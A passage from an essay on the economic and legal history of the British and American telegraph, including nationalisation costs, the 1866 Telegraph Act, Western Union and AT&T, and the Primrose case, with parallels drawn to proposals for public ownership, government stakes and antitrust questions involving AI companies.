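| Railways' rights | $3.5 million | $10–11 million |
| Rearranging and extending the lines | $1.5 million | $8.5 million, plus $2.5 million in repairs |
| Total | $33.6 million | $50–51 million |

The total was about £10 million, at Meyer's rate of roughly five dollars to the pound. In June 1868 the government had told the Commons to expect a total of $15 million to $20 million (£3 million to £4 million). The price of the companies attracted most of the criticism, but after 1869 it was the only item that officials forecast well. The overruns came from the railways and from building lines to small places. Scudamore had assumed that each new office would need three-quarters of a mile of line, but the first thousand or so needed about three miles each.

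### Service after 1870

| | Companies, 1868–69 | Post Office, 1879–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of twenty words within Great Britain | One to two shillings, by distance | One shilling |
| Telegraph offices | 2,155, plus 1,226 at railway stations | 3,929, plus 1,407 at railway stations |
| Telegrams a year | 6.5 million | 26.5 million |

The number of telegraph offices in London rose from 95 to 334 within a year. In February 1872 the Post Office checked 7,000 telegrams from large cities and found an average charge of 27 cents. Under the companies' 1865 tariff, the average would have been 52 cents.

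Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The Electric and International's average receipt per message halved from 99 cents in 1856 to 49 in 1865. At that pace it would have come close to the Post Office's price by 1874, although the tariff agreement of 1865 suggests that the companies had stopped competing on price. Telegrams increased by about 17 percent a year under the companies from 1855 to 1866, and by about 15 percent a year in the first decade under the Post Office. Growth usually slows as a business gets bigger, so the lower rate doesn't show that the state did worse, but it also isn't the leap that Scudamore had promised.

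State ownership most clearly helped small towns and villages that the companies had not served. Telegraph offices there rarely covered their costs. From 1873 the Treasury would not open one where it expected a loss unless private individuals guaranteed the cost. Expansion then nearly stopped, and the number of postal telegraph offices rose only from 3,756 in 1874 to 3,761 in 1878.

### Deficits and votes

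Scudamore had predicted that running costs would take 51 to 56 percent of receipts and leave a yearly surplus of $1.0 million to $1.8 million. Running costs averaged 92.5 percent of receipts up to 1901, and the surplus reached $1.0 million in only 13 of the 36 years to 1906.

His model was the penny post of 1839, which had more than doubled the number of letters in a year, but it was a poor guide. The Post Office's surplus on letters fell from $8.2 million to $2.5 million in that year and did not recover until 1863. Handling costs also rose with the number of telegrams. A mailbag of two hundred letters costs little more to move than a bag of one hundred, while an operator has to key every telegram separately. In 1876 a Post Office official put the cost of a telegram at 16 to 18 cents, of which about 13 went on accepting, sending, receiving and delivering it. Between 1870 and 1874 traffic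 rose by 81 percent and running costs by 110 percent.

Letters therefore kept a price advantage that no reform of the telegraph could remove. A telegram cost a shilling when a letter cost a penny, twelve times as much. According to History of Information's *The Electric Telegraph Company is Nationalized*, the telegraph was never as cheap as the post, and it gradually lost some of its traffic to the telephone.

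By 1880–81 the state telegraph was profitable, clearing $2.26 million that year against $1.63 million of interest on the bonds sold to buy it. Then the House of Commons intervened. Pay rises added $1.1 million to yearly costs by 1884–85, while receipts rose by only $750,000. In March 1883 Dr Cameron, a member for Glasgow, carried a resolution against the government for a minimum charge of sixpence (12 cents). The new charge, which covered twelve words including the address, took effect in October 1885. Telegrams then rose from 33 million to 50 million a year, and the surplus fell from $1.37 million to $440,000. Newspapers, which had campaigned for the purchase, sent their reports at special rates that did not cover the cost.

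Wages became an election issue. In 1868, the same year as the first Telegraph Act, Parliament gave the vote to postal and revenue staff. William Gladstone, then leader of the opposition, warned that organised staff could pressure members of Parliament, but nobody raised this in the debates on buying the telegraph. By the election of January 1906, according to the telegraph clerks' own association, nearly 450 of the 670 members had pledged to support an inquiry into postal pay. Wage spending per telegram rose from 11.5 cents in 1895–96 to 13 cents in 1902–03, more than the price of the cheapest telegram.

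### How much of a failure was it?

Meyer wrote his book to warn American cities against public ownership, and it is more about civil service unions than telegraphs. He treats pay rises as concessions to political pressure. But Henry Fawcett, the postmaster general who granted the rises of the early 1880s, considered them absolutely necessary. Captain Norton, who championed the clerks in Parliament, answered the charge of undue influence by saying that every other group of voters pressed its interests too.

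The deficits also look smaller per message than in Meyer's totals. In 1902–03 the telegraph lost $548,000 on 92.5 million telegrams, or about 0.6 cents each. Interest at 2.75 percent on the roughly $74 million invested adds about 2.2 cents. Taxpayers paid about 3 cents towards each telegram, in return for a uniform price and offices in places that no company had wanted to serve. A reader who values those things might think that a fair price, but the subsidy also went to people betting on horses and to businesses that could have paid the full cost.

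Meyer's best evidence concerns Parliament's control of the telegraph. The state telegraph failed financially because members of Parliament could lower prices and raise wages without having to find the money. The purchase price was not the cause, since Meyer's own figures show that the telegraph was covering its interest ten years after the transfer. American campaigners for a postal telegraph met the same objection to political control.

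### The telephone

The 1869 monopoly covered inventions that Parliament had never discussed. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, so telephone companies needed a licence from the Post Office, whose telegraph service they threatened. From 1892–93 to 1905–06 the National Telephone Company paid $8.55 million in royalties, which the Post Office counted as telegraph revenue. Without them, its telegraph would have fallen about $10 million short of its costs over those fourteen years, not counting interest.

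The Post Office had a motive and the legal means to hold back the telephone. In March 1885 the postmaster general warned the Commons about competition from the telephone. Historians have usually concluded that government policy delayed the telephone in Britain, but research into how people used early telephones between 1877 and 1893 attributes the pattern of growth to users instead. State ownership probably did some harm, since telephone companies had to pay the Post Office a licence fee to compete with it, but the evidence does not show how much. The state took over the trunk lines in the 1890s and the rest of the system in 1912.

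### Nationalising an AI company

Schneier and Sanders want the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the stock market turns against the companies. They would run research as a national laboratory under congressional oversight and hand the data centres to local or regional public owners. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay. The condition has not been met for Anthropic, which has since sold shares to the public and has not been rejected by investors.

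Waiting for a collapse would avoid Britain's first mistake, which was to buy a growing business from sellers who knew that the government was in a hurry. But the British formula of twenty times annual profit could not set a price for a company that was making a loss. For the formula to match OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the company would need a profit of $42.6 billion a year.

The plan could also run into another problem that Britain had. Once the telegraph companies knew that the state might buy them, they stopped expanding and let maintenance slip. AI investors who expected the state to step in and pay them nothing would have reason to withdraw early, which could bring on the collapse that would trigger the plan. A rule written in advance for valuing the assets would help, as long as it did not depend on a figure the company could still change.

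Investment is the larger difficulty. Britain spent $11 million on its telegraph network in the first three and a half years, then about $1 million a year for the next three decades, and the network kept working. An AI laboratory funded that way would fall behind within months. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research portfolio at $200 billion, and Anthropic alone has committed to spending about four times that on computing over the coming years. Schneier and Sanders answer that a public laboratory should train fewer models and judge each by its cost and public benefit. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful public service, but it would leave the frontier to developers that keep spending.

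Wages would cause a state-owned AI developer different trouble from what they caused Britain's telegraph service. Telegraph clerks were numerous, did routine work and had no rival telegraph to join after 1870, so they used their votes to seek better pay. AI researchers are few, and other companies would hire them at once. Parliament also provided for the staff it displaced. By May 1871, according to Hansard, the record of its debates, some 171 former company employees had claimed pensions and 147 had received payments.

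Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would pay the owners nothing. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, and proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. His strongest point is the cost of compensation, and Britain's experience supports it. But the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so the owners would ask a court to set the price that Ackerman wants to avoid. Britain's sellers stopped fighting once they had terms they liked, but owners who expected nothing would keep fighting. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Public ownership would embed the technology further unless Congress limited what the government could do with it.

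### A government share

President Trump proposed something milder on 5 June 2026, saying that the government might take shares in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The talk surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. On 2 July The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks on a deal. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the other leading companies to give 5 percent as well. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) put the value of OpenAI's 5 percent at about $42.6 billion.

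The talks do not seem to have led anywhere yet. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), published four days after the first reports, reported that Anthropic, the second company on the president's list, was not in discussions. Later news coverage mentions no agreement, and it is unknown whether the talks ended or went quiet.

A donated share avoids Britain's problem with price, since the government pays nothing, and it leaves investment to the company. The public gets a dividend if the company ever earns enough to pay one. The government would have little say in how a model works or when it is released, because 5 percent of the votes decides very little. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the contest is over authority rather than ownership, and that Washington is gaining authority through early access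 to models and pressure on releases while the companies stay private. In 2026 the government got Anthropic to restrict a model without owning any of the company.

The British Post Office earned money from the telegraph and also decided who could compete with it, including telephone companies. A government that owned shares in AI companies might face a similar conflict of interest. If it held 5 percent of every leading company, it would have no reason to favour one of them over another, but it would lose money whenever a newcomer or a free open-weight model took their customers, and it would also write the rules for those rivals. Paying the dividends into a fund whose managers had no part in regulation would weaken the conflict without removing it, because elected officials would still want the fund to grow.

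Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects full and partial state ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake. He argues that officials would favor certain companies, that companies would court politicians instead of customers, and that the state would gain influence over the output of AI models. He points out that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open.

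Britain's experience supports his argument about politics. Its unprofitable telegraph offices and sixpenny telegram closely resemble the steel plant. But the pressure in Britain came mostly from voters, newspapers and employees who wanted a cheaper service or better pay, and much less from companies seeking protection.

The Post Office had a mixed record on innovation. It was good at improving the telegraph. It raised the number of messages one wire could carry at once from one in 1870 to as many as six in 1895, and the standard speed on some circuits from 60–80 words a minute to 400. But it had less reason to welcome a technology that would replace the telegraph, which is the greater worry for AI because methods go out of date so quickly.

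Thierer's warning about speech applies more strongly to France, where officials could refuse a message, than to Britain. British newspapers backed state ownership because a private cartel was deciding what news they received. Public ownership gave editors more choice, but it also gave them a subsidy that made them less likely to complain about the state.

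## Competition law, new entrants and forced separation

While Frank Scudamore was making the case for a state telegraph in London, Congress tried to weaken Western Union by helping other companies compete with it. The Telegraph Act of 24 July 1866 opened new routes to rivals and gave the federal government a right to buy the lines, but the government never used that right. Western Union kept most of the market until 1909, when AT&T bought control of it. AT&T gave up control in 1913 under threat of an antitrust suit.

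### From one rival to any rival

Senator John Sherman of Ohio, who later gave his name to the main American antitrust law, at first wanted to help a single company. His bill of April 1866 would have chartered the National Telegraph Company, with up to $10 million of capital and the right to build along every post road, meaning any route Congress had designated for mail. In return, the company would carry government telegrams at a discount and agree to a method of pricing its lines if the government wanted to buy them. Sherman's older brother Charles sat on its board, as Aaron Honsowetz notes in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication.

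Sherman argued that a company would compete better with Western Union if it alone had these privileges. He had a point, since the privileges would give a newcomer no advantage if Western Union had them too. But Senators James Grimes of Iowa and John Conness of California objected to favouring one company, and Sherman rewrote the bill to cover any telegraph company that accepted its terms.

Federal permission was valuable because states and cities often decided who could build. In 1852 California gave one company a 15-year exclusive right to run a line between San Francisco, Sacramento and three other towns. In 1865 the Franklin Telegraph Company had so much trouble getting a franchise in New York City that it merged with a company that already had one.

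The final Act had four sections:

- Under section 1, any telegraph company organised under a state's laws could build across federal land, along military and post roads, and over or under navigable waters, provided it did not obstruct ships or ordinary travel. On federal land it could take stone and timber and claim up to 40 acres for a station, with at least 15 miles between stations.
- Under section 2, government telegrams went ahead of all others, at prices that the postmaster general set each year.
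- Section 3 barred companies from transferring these rights to anyone else. It also allowed the government, after five years, to buy the lines and property of any or all of the companies at an appraised value. The postmaster general would choose two appraisers, the company two, and those four a fifth.
- Under section 4, a company had to file a written acceptance before it used any of the rights.

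The Act did not limit what companies charged the public or tell the five appraisers how to value a line. The right to buy began in 1871, because the U.S. Congress allowed a purchase "at any time after the expiration of five years". Congress later restated the right with no end date in *Telegraphs*, a title of the Revised Statutes. Janson and Yoo incorrectly treat it as an option that expired in 1871.

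### Western Union uses the Act

Western Union accepted the Act's terms on 5 June 1867 and later used them against a much smaller company. The Pensacola Telegraph Company, which had $5,000 of capital, ran a 47-mile line along a railway from Pensacola to the Alabama border. In December 1866, five months after Congress passed the Act, Florida gave the company the sole right to run telegraphs in the state's two westernmost counties. In 1874 the railway let Western Union put up its own wire along the same tracks, and the Pensacola company sued.

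Western Union won *Pensacola Telegraph Company v. Western Union Telegraph Company* in the U.S. Supreme Court in March 1878, by six votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's summary of the case. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that Congress's powers over commerce and the mail "keep pace with the progress of the country", from the horse and rider to the telegraph. He read the Act as forbidding state telegraph monopolies on all post roads, including those outside federal land. Every railway was a post road by law, so the ruling affected nearly every route a telegraph company would want.

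Waite also held that the Act gave no company a right to enter private land without the owner's consent. Railways could therefore still keep a rival telegraph company off their land, though states no longer could. This favoured companies that already had agreements with the railways, especially Western Union.

Justice Stephen Field dissented. He thought Congress had meant the law to cover only roads on federal land, and that investors would often refuse to build a risky line without a period of exclusive rights. He also warned that an out-of-state company could now run wires along a city's streets while neither the city nor the state had any power over its charges. His warning about charges was sound, because the ruling weakened local regulators and Congress had not created a federal one to replace them.

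### The campaign for a postal telegraph

Some reformers thought competition would never be enough. In 1866 Postmaster General William Dennison advised the Senate against a government telegraph because he doubted that it would pay or suit the American political system. Britain's purchase of its telegraphs changed the debate. In 1871 Postmaster General John Creswell recommended a postal telegraph, and President Ulysses Grant asked Congress to consider it favourably.

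The reformers had three competing plans. Representative Elihu Washburne of Illinois wanted a government line between Washington and New York that would charge 15 cents for ten words and show what the Post Office could do. His brother Cadwallader, a representative from Wisconsin, wanted to buy every line in the country under the 1866 Act. Gardiner Hubbard, who later financed Alexander Graham Bell, wanted Congress to charter a private company that would work with the Post Office. The company would serve every town of at least 5,000 people, and customers could drop their telegrams into street letter boxes.

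Creswell opposed Hubbard's plan almost as firmly as Western Union did. He thought a postal telegraph should belong entirely to the government, and the government should not favour one private company over another. Grimes and Conness had made the same objection to Sherman's bill. A Senate committee reported in favour of Hubbard's bill, but after a short debate the Senate postponed it indefinitely. Congress considered both approaches again in 1871 and 1872 and passed neither.

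The campaign lasted from 1866 to about 1920, according to Hochfelder's *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (2002), and its supporters introduced more than seventy bills by 1890. A 1914 Post Office report, which Janson and Yoo cite, counted sixteen favourable committee reports, but none of the bills became law. Committee members could endorse the idea without finding the money for the purchase plan, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

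Presidents also disagreed about government ownership. In 1912, Postmaster General Frank Hitchcock again proposed that the government buy the telegraph, and President William Howard Taft publicly disagreed. Taft said he would find the case strong if the government could offer equal service at a lower price, but he had seen no evidence that it could. Hitchcock's successor, Albert Burleson, renewed the proposal in 1913 and added the telephone.

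### Western Union's defence

Nonnenmacher credits Western Union's lobbyists with blocking almost every bill, and says that the few rules Congress passed either helped the company or went unenforced. Much of the lobbying was public. The company printed rebuttals, sent witnesses to committees and reprinted friendly editorials. Newspapers were natural allies because they got much of their news over its wires, under an agreement with the Associated Press.

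Western Union's most ingenious argument was that the 1866 Act was a compact. William Orton, the company's president, argued in *A Letter to the Postmaster-General* (December 1873) that because the telegraph companies had agreed to sell their lines to the government on request, the government was bound in honour not to compete with them until it bought the lines. A House committee had accepted this argument in early 1869, when it unanimously opposed three bills, including Hubbard's and Elihu Washburne's.

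The Act contained no such promise. But if Congress accepted the argument, a clause that should have threatened Western Union would instead protect it from a government-backed rival. Reformers would then be left with only the most expensive plan, which was to buy everything.

Estimates of what the telegraph system was worth varied widely. Creswell estimated that the government could duplicate the country's lines for $11.88 million. His only expert witness put the figure at about $18 million before import duty on the wire, which Orton said would bring it to more than $20 million. Orton put the companies' market value at no less than $50 million. Much of the difference came from expected profits, which raise a company's market value but not the cost of duplicating its lines. Under the Act, the fifth appraiser might have had to choose between duplication cost and market value, a difference of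 about $38 million.

The political objections were stronger. In its 1869 pamphlet, Western Union reprinted a Cincinnati editorial that imagined the party in power reading its opponents' telegrams during a presidential election and handing out fifty thousand new government jobs. The New York Tribune recalled that under Andrew Jackson, postal officials had removed abolitionist papers from the mail with the tacit approval of the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, who later sold Morse's patent rights. The fear was reasonable because American postmasters owed their jobs to the party in power, though a private monopoly's clerks could read telegrams too.

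The company also pointed out that Hubbard's plan guaranteed service to only 313 places, while more than 3,800 smaller places already had an office. If a subsidised rival took the busy routes, the small offices might close. Scudamore made the same argument in Britain, where it helped to justify a state monopoly.

Orton also used Britain as a warning. The Post Office there had spent more than £800,000 of savings-bank deposits on its telegraph, and the postmaster general had resigned over it. Orton said that the British service had not covered its working expenses in any year, but he was counting spending that the Post Office treated as investment.

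### Prices, profits and rivals

Western Union began with more than 90 percent of the market. According to Nonnenmacher, its average price per message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, while its profits stayed at 30 to 40 percent of revenue.

The fall in price is less certain than it looks. Western Union's own figure for the year to June 1867 was 57 cents a message. Most of the disagreement is about the number of messages, which Nonnenmacher puts at 5.8 million and the company put at 10.1 million, including about 2 million special press messages.

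The dollar's value also changed. After the Civil War, paper money was worth less than gold, and the company used a rate of $1.48 in paper to one gold dollar for 1866. At that rate, the 1867 price was 74 cents in gold by Nonnenmacher's figure, or 39 cents by the company's. By 1900 a paper dollar was worth a gold one, so the price in gold had fallen by between about a fifth and three-fifths.

Western Union's profits are better evidence of how little pressure it faced from rivals. At 30 cents each, the 63.2 million messages of 1900 would have brought in about $19 million, of which roughly $5.7 million to $7.6 million was profit. Without any profit, the average price would have been 18 to 21 cents. Some of the profit was a normal return to investors, but competitors would usually have driven down a margin this large over three decades.

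The British telegraph offers a rough comparison:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the early 1870s | 50 cents on average for ten words, address free | 24 cents for twenty words |
| Price around 1900 | 30 cents on average | 12 cents minimum for twelve words, including the address |
| Costs per dollar of receipts | 60–70 cents | 92.5 cents, before interest |
| Telegrams per person in the early 1870s | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
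| Telegrams per person around 1900 | About 0.8 on Western Union's lines | About 2.2 |

Orton argued in 1873 that fifty cents in American paper money bought little more than an English shilling, especially in labour. He also counted more than 20 million American telegrams a year, against 16.5 million in Britain, which had fewer people. The two countries used the telegraph about equally then, but by 1900 the British sent well over twice as many telegrams per person. The American figure for 1900 covers only Western Union, but adding smaller companies would raise it only to about one telegram per person. The telephone probably replaced some short-distance telegrams, and it spread faster in the United States.

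Around 1900, American telegrams cost 18 cents more than British ones, and Western Union's profit of 9 to 12 cents a message accounts for at least half of that difference. American telegrams also tended to travel further, and taxpayers covered part of the cost of British ones.

The most serious challenge came from Jay Gould, a financier with railway interests. As Hochfelder explains, Gould acquired a small company, the Atlantic and Pacific, in 1874 and used his access to railway land to turn it into a major competitor. Western Union bought it in late 1877, which gave Gould a large block of Western Union stock. In 1879 he started again with a company that he soon renamed the American Union. By early 1881 he had taken working control of Western Union from William Vanderbilt.

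Gould had little need of the 1866 Act to get onto land that his own railways controlled. Elsewhere the courts helped him, as when the judge in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. American Union Tel. Co.* refused to enforce an 1870 contract that Western Union said gave it exclusive use of a railway's land. But no law stopped him from using the rivals he built as a way into the monopoly. Section 3 of the Act barred a company from transferring its federal rights, but this did little to check mergers when the buyer had filed its own acceptance, because the buyer already had the same rights.

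The Postal Telegraph Company lasted longer. In the 1880s John Mackay, who had made a fortune in silver mining, built it by buying bankrupt telegraph firms and connecting their lines. At various times it had 10 to 20 percent of the market. It gave many customers an alternative, but Western Union's margins suggest it did not force a lasting price war.

### Did the Act open the market?

Honsowetz argues that once local franchises no longer protected telegraph companies, they had less to gain from lobbying city councils and more to gain from research. In 1872, Western Union bought Joseph Stearns's duplex, which sent two messages at once over a single wire. It later fought Gould for Thomas Edison's quadplex, which sent four. Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell were trying to send even more when they arrived at the telephone. On this account, the Act helped produce the telephone, which eventually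 displaced the telegraph.

The dates weaken this claim. The Supreme Court did not confirm that the Act overrode exclusive state grants until 1878, six years after Western Union bought the duplex and two years after Bell applied for his telephone patent. Companies may have expected that ruling, but a monopoly would also have had reason to want a machine that saved it from stringing a second wire. The British Post Office made similar improvements without facing any telegraph competitor.

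Orton unintentionally gave better evidence for Honsowetz's side. Defending Western Union against the charge that it cut prices to destroy its rivals, he wrote that "in no case have they been the first to reduce rates" on competing routes. Customers on those routes therefore got lower prices because a rival had arrived. Western Union introduced half-price night telegrams around 1870, while Congress was debating a government telegraph, so the threat of legislation may have helped customers too.

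Wolff defends the Act on different grounds. He writes that by accepting its terms, Western Union acknowledged that the government had an interest in how it ran the telegraph, though he grants that the Act is easy to dismiss as a weak compromise. Orton still cited the same terms as a reason for Congress not to intervene.

The Act ended local monopolies but not the national one. It made entry legal, but entry was still expensive. A rival needed wires in most of the cities its customers wrote to, and the consent of the railways in between. Western Union could also buy a rival that succeeded.

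### AT&T buys control and gives it up

In 1879 Western Union and the Bell telephone company signed a contract that left the telephone to Bell and the telegraph to Western Union. In 1903 AT&T, which Bell's owners had set up to run long-distance lines, nevertheless tried to buy both telegraph companies. Its lawyer reported that Clarence Mackay and George Gould, the sons who now controlled them, had "social aspirations" and wanted to retire from the business. The plan collapsed, apparently because Mackay thought he would end up running AT&T and Gould was not ready to sell.

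In 1909 AT&T gained control of Western Union by buying 30 percent of its stock. It wanted the telephone interests that Western Union still owned, and it could save money by having telegraph and telephone staff share offices and wires. Nonnenmacher thinks the takeover revived Western Union, whose earlier managers had paid large dividends and reinvested little. But the takeover also put the two main ways of sending an urgent message under one company's control.

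In 1911 the Justice Department used the Sherman Act to break up Standard Oil, the dominant oil company, which made a case against AT&T a credible threat. At the same time, the Postal Telegraph Company and the independent telephone companies were pressing for regulation. In December 1913 AT&T promised to sell its Western Union shares, to let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines, and to stop buying competing telephone companies. The promise is known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after Nathan Kingsbury, the vice-president who made it.

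AT&T gave up its shares without a trial, but the sale did not keep it out of the telegraph business. In 1930 it bought the Teletype Corporation, which made printing telegraph machines. Western Union bought $10 million of equipment from Teletype that year, and so depended on a rival for machinery. By 1938 AT&T carried 18 percent of telegraph traffic, compared with 15 percent for Postal and 64 percent for Western Union, which absorbed Postal in 1943. Janson and Yoo argue that, until the wartime government encouraged mergers in 1918, the commitment did more to hold back a telephone monopoly than historians usually think.

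### Cloud companies' shares in AI companies

AT&T's stake in Western Union resembles cloud companies' stakes in AI developers. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, though without votes or a board seat. All three investors also sell computing power to AI developers and offer their own models.

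A 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, described deals in which the developer had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Some deals also gave investors the right to be consulted on decisions or to see confidential information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other developers to get computing power. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, so it could not investigate the partnership as a merger.

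AT&T's experience suggests that ownership is only part of the problem. Making a cloud company sell its shares in an AI company would not change who owns the data centres, just as AT&T's sale of its Western Union shares in 1913 did not stop it from becoming Western Union's supplier. Contract terms matter more, particularly those that stop an AI company from buying computing power elsewhere or reveal its plans to a competitor. A ban on such terms would also stay useful as models change.

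Separating the companies too early has a drawback, because Western Union gained from AT&T's management and AI developers have needed the cloud companies' money to train their models. This reason for waiting is weaker once a developer can raise money from the public, as Anthropic now can.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law can also get in the way of safety. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait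 for one.

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the subscribers have to prove that there was an agreement. Several executives expressing the same opinion in public is not, by itself, an agreement. If the subscribers prove there was one, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction. The justices held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

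The antitrust risk of an agreement between AI companies depends largely on what they agree to do. Sharing a method of testing whether a model can help build a weapon carries little risk, because each company remains free to release what it likes. A joint limit on how fast models improve is closer to a cartel cutting its output, even if the companies are sincere. Yet the people most worried about a race between AI developers see such a limit as the most important agreement.

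The telegraph companies' agreements give some reason to be suspicious of agreements among AI developers. The American Telegraph Confederation of 1853 had a useful aim but shut out companies with rival machines, and the treaty of 1857 simply divided up territory. Leading AI developers could write safety terms that only they could afford to meet, excluding smaller firms or the makers of open-weight models. A voluntary slowdown would also have the same weakness as the Confederation, which could not force its members to comply.

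Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about federal prosecution, but it would help less with a case like the one in September, because customers are suing and a Justice Department promise not to sue does not bind them. Only Congress could give companies firm protection against private suits.

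Congress could also set the limit itself, which would remove the need for a private agreement and bind companies that would have refused to join one. AI companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition among them. If Congress preferred a waiver, it could offer the same public terms to every developer, as Grimes and Conness insisted it do for telegraph companies in 1866. The same terms could still help some companies more than others. Western Union, the company Sherman had hoped to weaken, gained the most from the Telegraph Act in the Pensacola case.

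## The duty to serve every customer

The Telegraph Act of 1866 let the postmaster general set the price of government telegrams but did not regulate what anyone else paid. A private customer who thought Western Union had overcharged or neglected them had to rely on state law. Over the next four decades, state legislatures, judges and finally Congress came to treat the telegraph much like a common carrier, a business legally bound to serve all customers on fair and equal terms. Newspapers had a strong reason to want this, because they could not compete without telegraphic news and Western Union gave some of them a far better deal than others.

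### Cheap news for favoured newspapers

The Associated Press (AP) began in New York in 1846, and by 1867 it was a coalition of regional press associations that the New York papers dominated. Blondheim notes in *Rehearsal for media regulation* that most Americans knew of Western Union but few had heard of the AP, although nearly all newspaper readers read its dispatches. Contemporaries called Western Union and the AP "a double-headed monopoly".

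Under an exclusive contract, the AP sent its news over Western Union's wires at much lower rates than rival news services could get. According to *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* (Kovarik, 2023), the AP also shielded Western Union from criticism in the press. Rival telegraph companies therefore had little chance of winning the AP's business, and other news services could hardly match its costs. AP members could also keep new papers out of the association, which made it hard to start a newspaper in a city that already had a member.

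Some of the AP's advantage came from sharing costs. If a report cost $100 to gather and send, and fifty newspapers took it, each paid $2. A paper that wanted its own report paid the full $100, even if Western Union charged everyone the same rate.

Kovarik counts 96 bills and resolutions and 48 committee reports on the combination between 1870 and 1910. Most of the proposals would have moved the telegraph to the Post Office. The exclusive contract and the unequal rates are well documented, and a Nebraska newspaper later proved in court that the rates were unequal. Critics also alleged sham competitors and contracts that forbade criticism, but those charges are harder to confirm. Some critics wanted a government telegraph or, like Gardiner Hubbard, a charter for their own company. The friendly editorials that Western Union reprinted in 1869 are consistent with a bargain for good coverage, but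 editors also had their own reasons to fear a telegraph run by politicians.

Bell was trying to build a better telegraph, though Hubbard hoped the experiments would undermine Western Union's patents. Kovarik therefore goes too far in writing that Bell's telephone came about specifically to get around the telegraph monopoly.

The AP could also distort the news without anyone ordering it to. In 1914 the socialist magazine *The Masses* accused it of bias against striking miners in the Appalachian coalfields. The AP accepted reports only from its members, and coal companies owned the newspapers in West Virginia. The AP sued the magazine for libel and later dropped the case.

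### Penalties for delay

Some states fined telegraph companies for poor service. A Georgia law of 1887 required them to accept messages and deliver them with due diligence, or pay $100, about three hundred times the average price of a telegram in 1900. A fixed sum suited ordinary customers, who would have struggled to prove their losses from a late message. Western Union argued that a state could not regulate messages that crossed its borders. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law for telegrams sent into Georgia from elsewhere in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. James* (1896).

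Judges also applied the duty of equal service between rival companies. In 1891 a telephone company in Delaware refused to supply a telegraph company with telephones unless it promised not to use them for taking and sending telegrams. The telephone company had already supplied a competing telegraph company without that condition. The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Delaware held that the telephone company, which ran the only exchange in the city, was a common carrier.

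### The wool telegram

The leading case on a telegraph company's duties arose from a one-letter error in a telegram. On 16 June 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, sent his agent in Kansas a coded message that included the word "bay", which in their private code meant "I have bought". The message reached a relay station at Brookville, Kansas, correctly, but the operator at the next station wrote down "buy", which differs from "bay" by one dot in Morse code. The agent bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers.

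Primrose had paid $1.15. The terms on the back of the form offered him more protection at a higher price:

- For half the fee again, about 58 cents, Western Union would telegraph the message back to Philadelphia for checking. This would probably have caught the error, but the company's liability for a repeated message was still only fifty times the fee.
- For a further 2 percent of the amount at risk on a long route, the sender could insure the message. Insuring against a loss of $20,000 would have cost $400.
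- For an ordinary message, Western Union owed nothing beyond the fee, even if its own staff were careless.

In *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld those terms. It agreed that telegraph companies did public work and had to serve all customers alike, but held that they "are not common carriers" and did not have to meet the same standard of liability. A railway could ask the owner of a crate what it was worth, but a telegraph clerk had no way to judge the importance of a message, especially one in cipher, and transmission was prone to error. Telegraph companies could therefore limit what they paid for negligence to a reasonable sum, though they could not escape liability altogether. Primrose received nothing because he had not asked for his $1.15 back.

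A Maine court had taken the opposite view in an earlier case, holding that a company in full control of its own staff and wires should not charge customers extra to guard against its own negligence. This is a good objection, because a company that pays only $1.15 for a ruinous mistake has little reason to hire careful operators. But other customers would have borne the cost of full liability. Western Union would have needed the entire fee from about 17,400 such messages to cover Primrose's loss.

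### Messages about the dying

Western Union's clerks could not have understood Primrose's telegram, but they could understand one telling someone that their mother was dying. Around 1900, families who had missed a deathbed or a funeral sued over late or undelivered telegrams. American courts did not normally award damages for grief without physical injury, but Atkinson's *What the Telegraph Can Teach Us About the Moral Economy* recounts that nearly half the state courts that heard these cases did.

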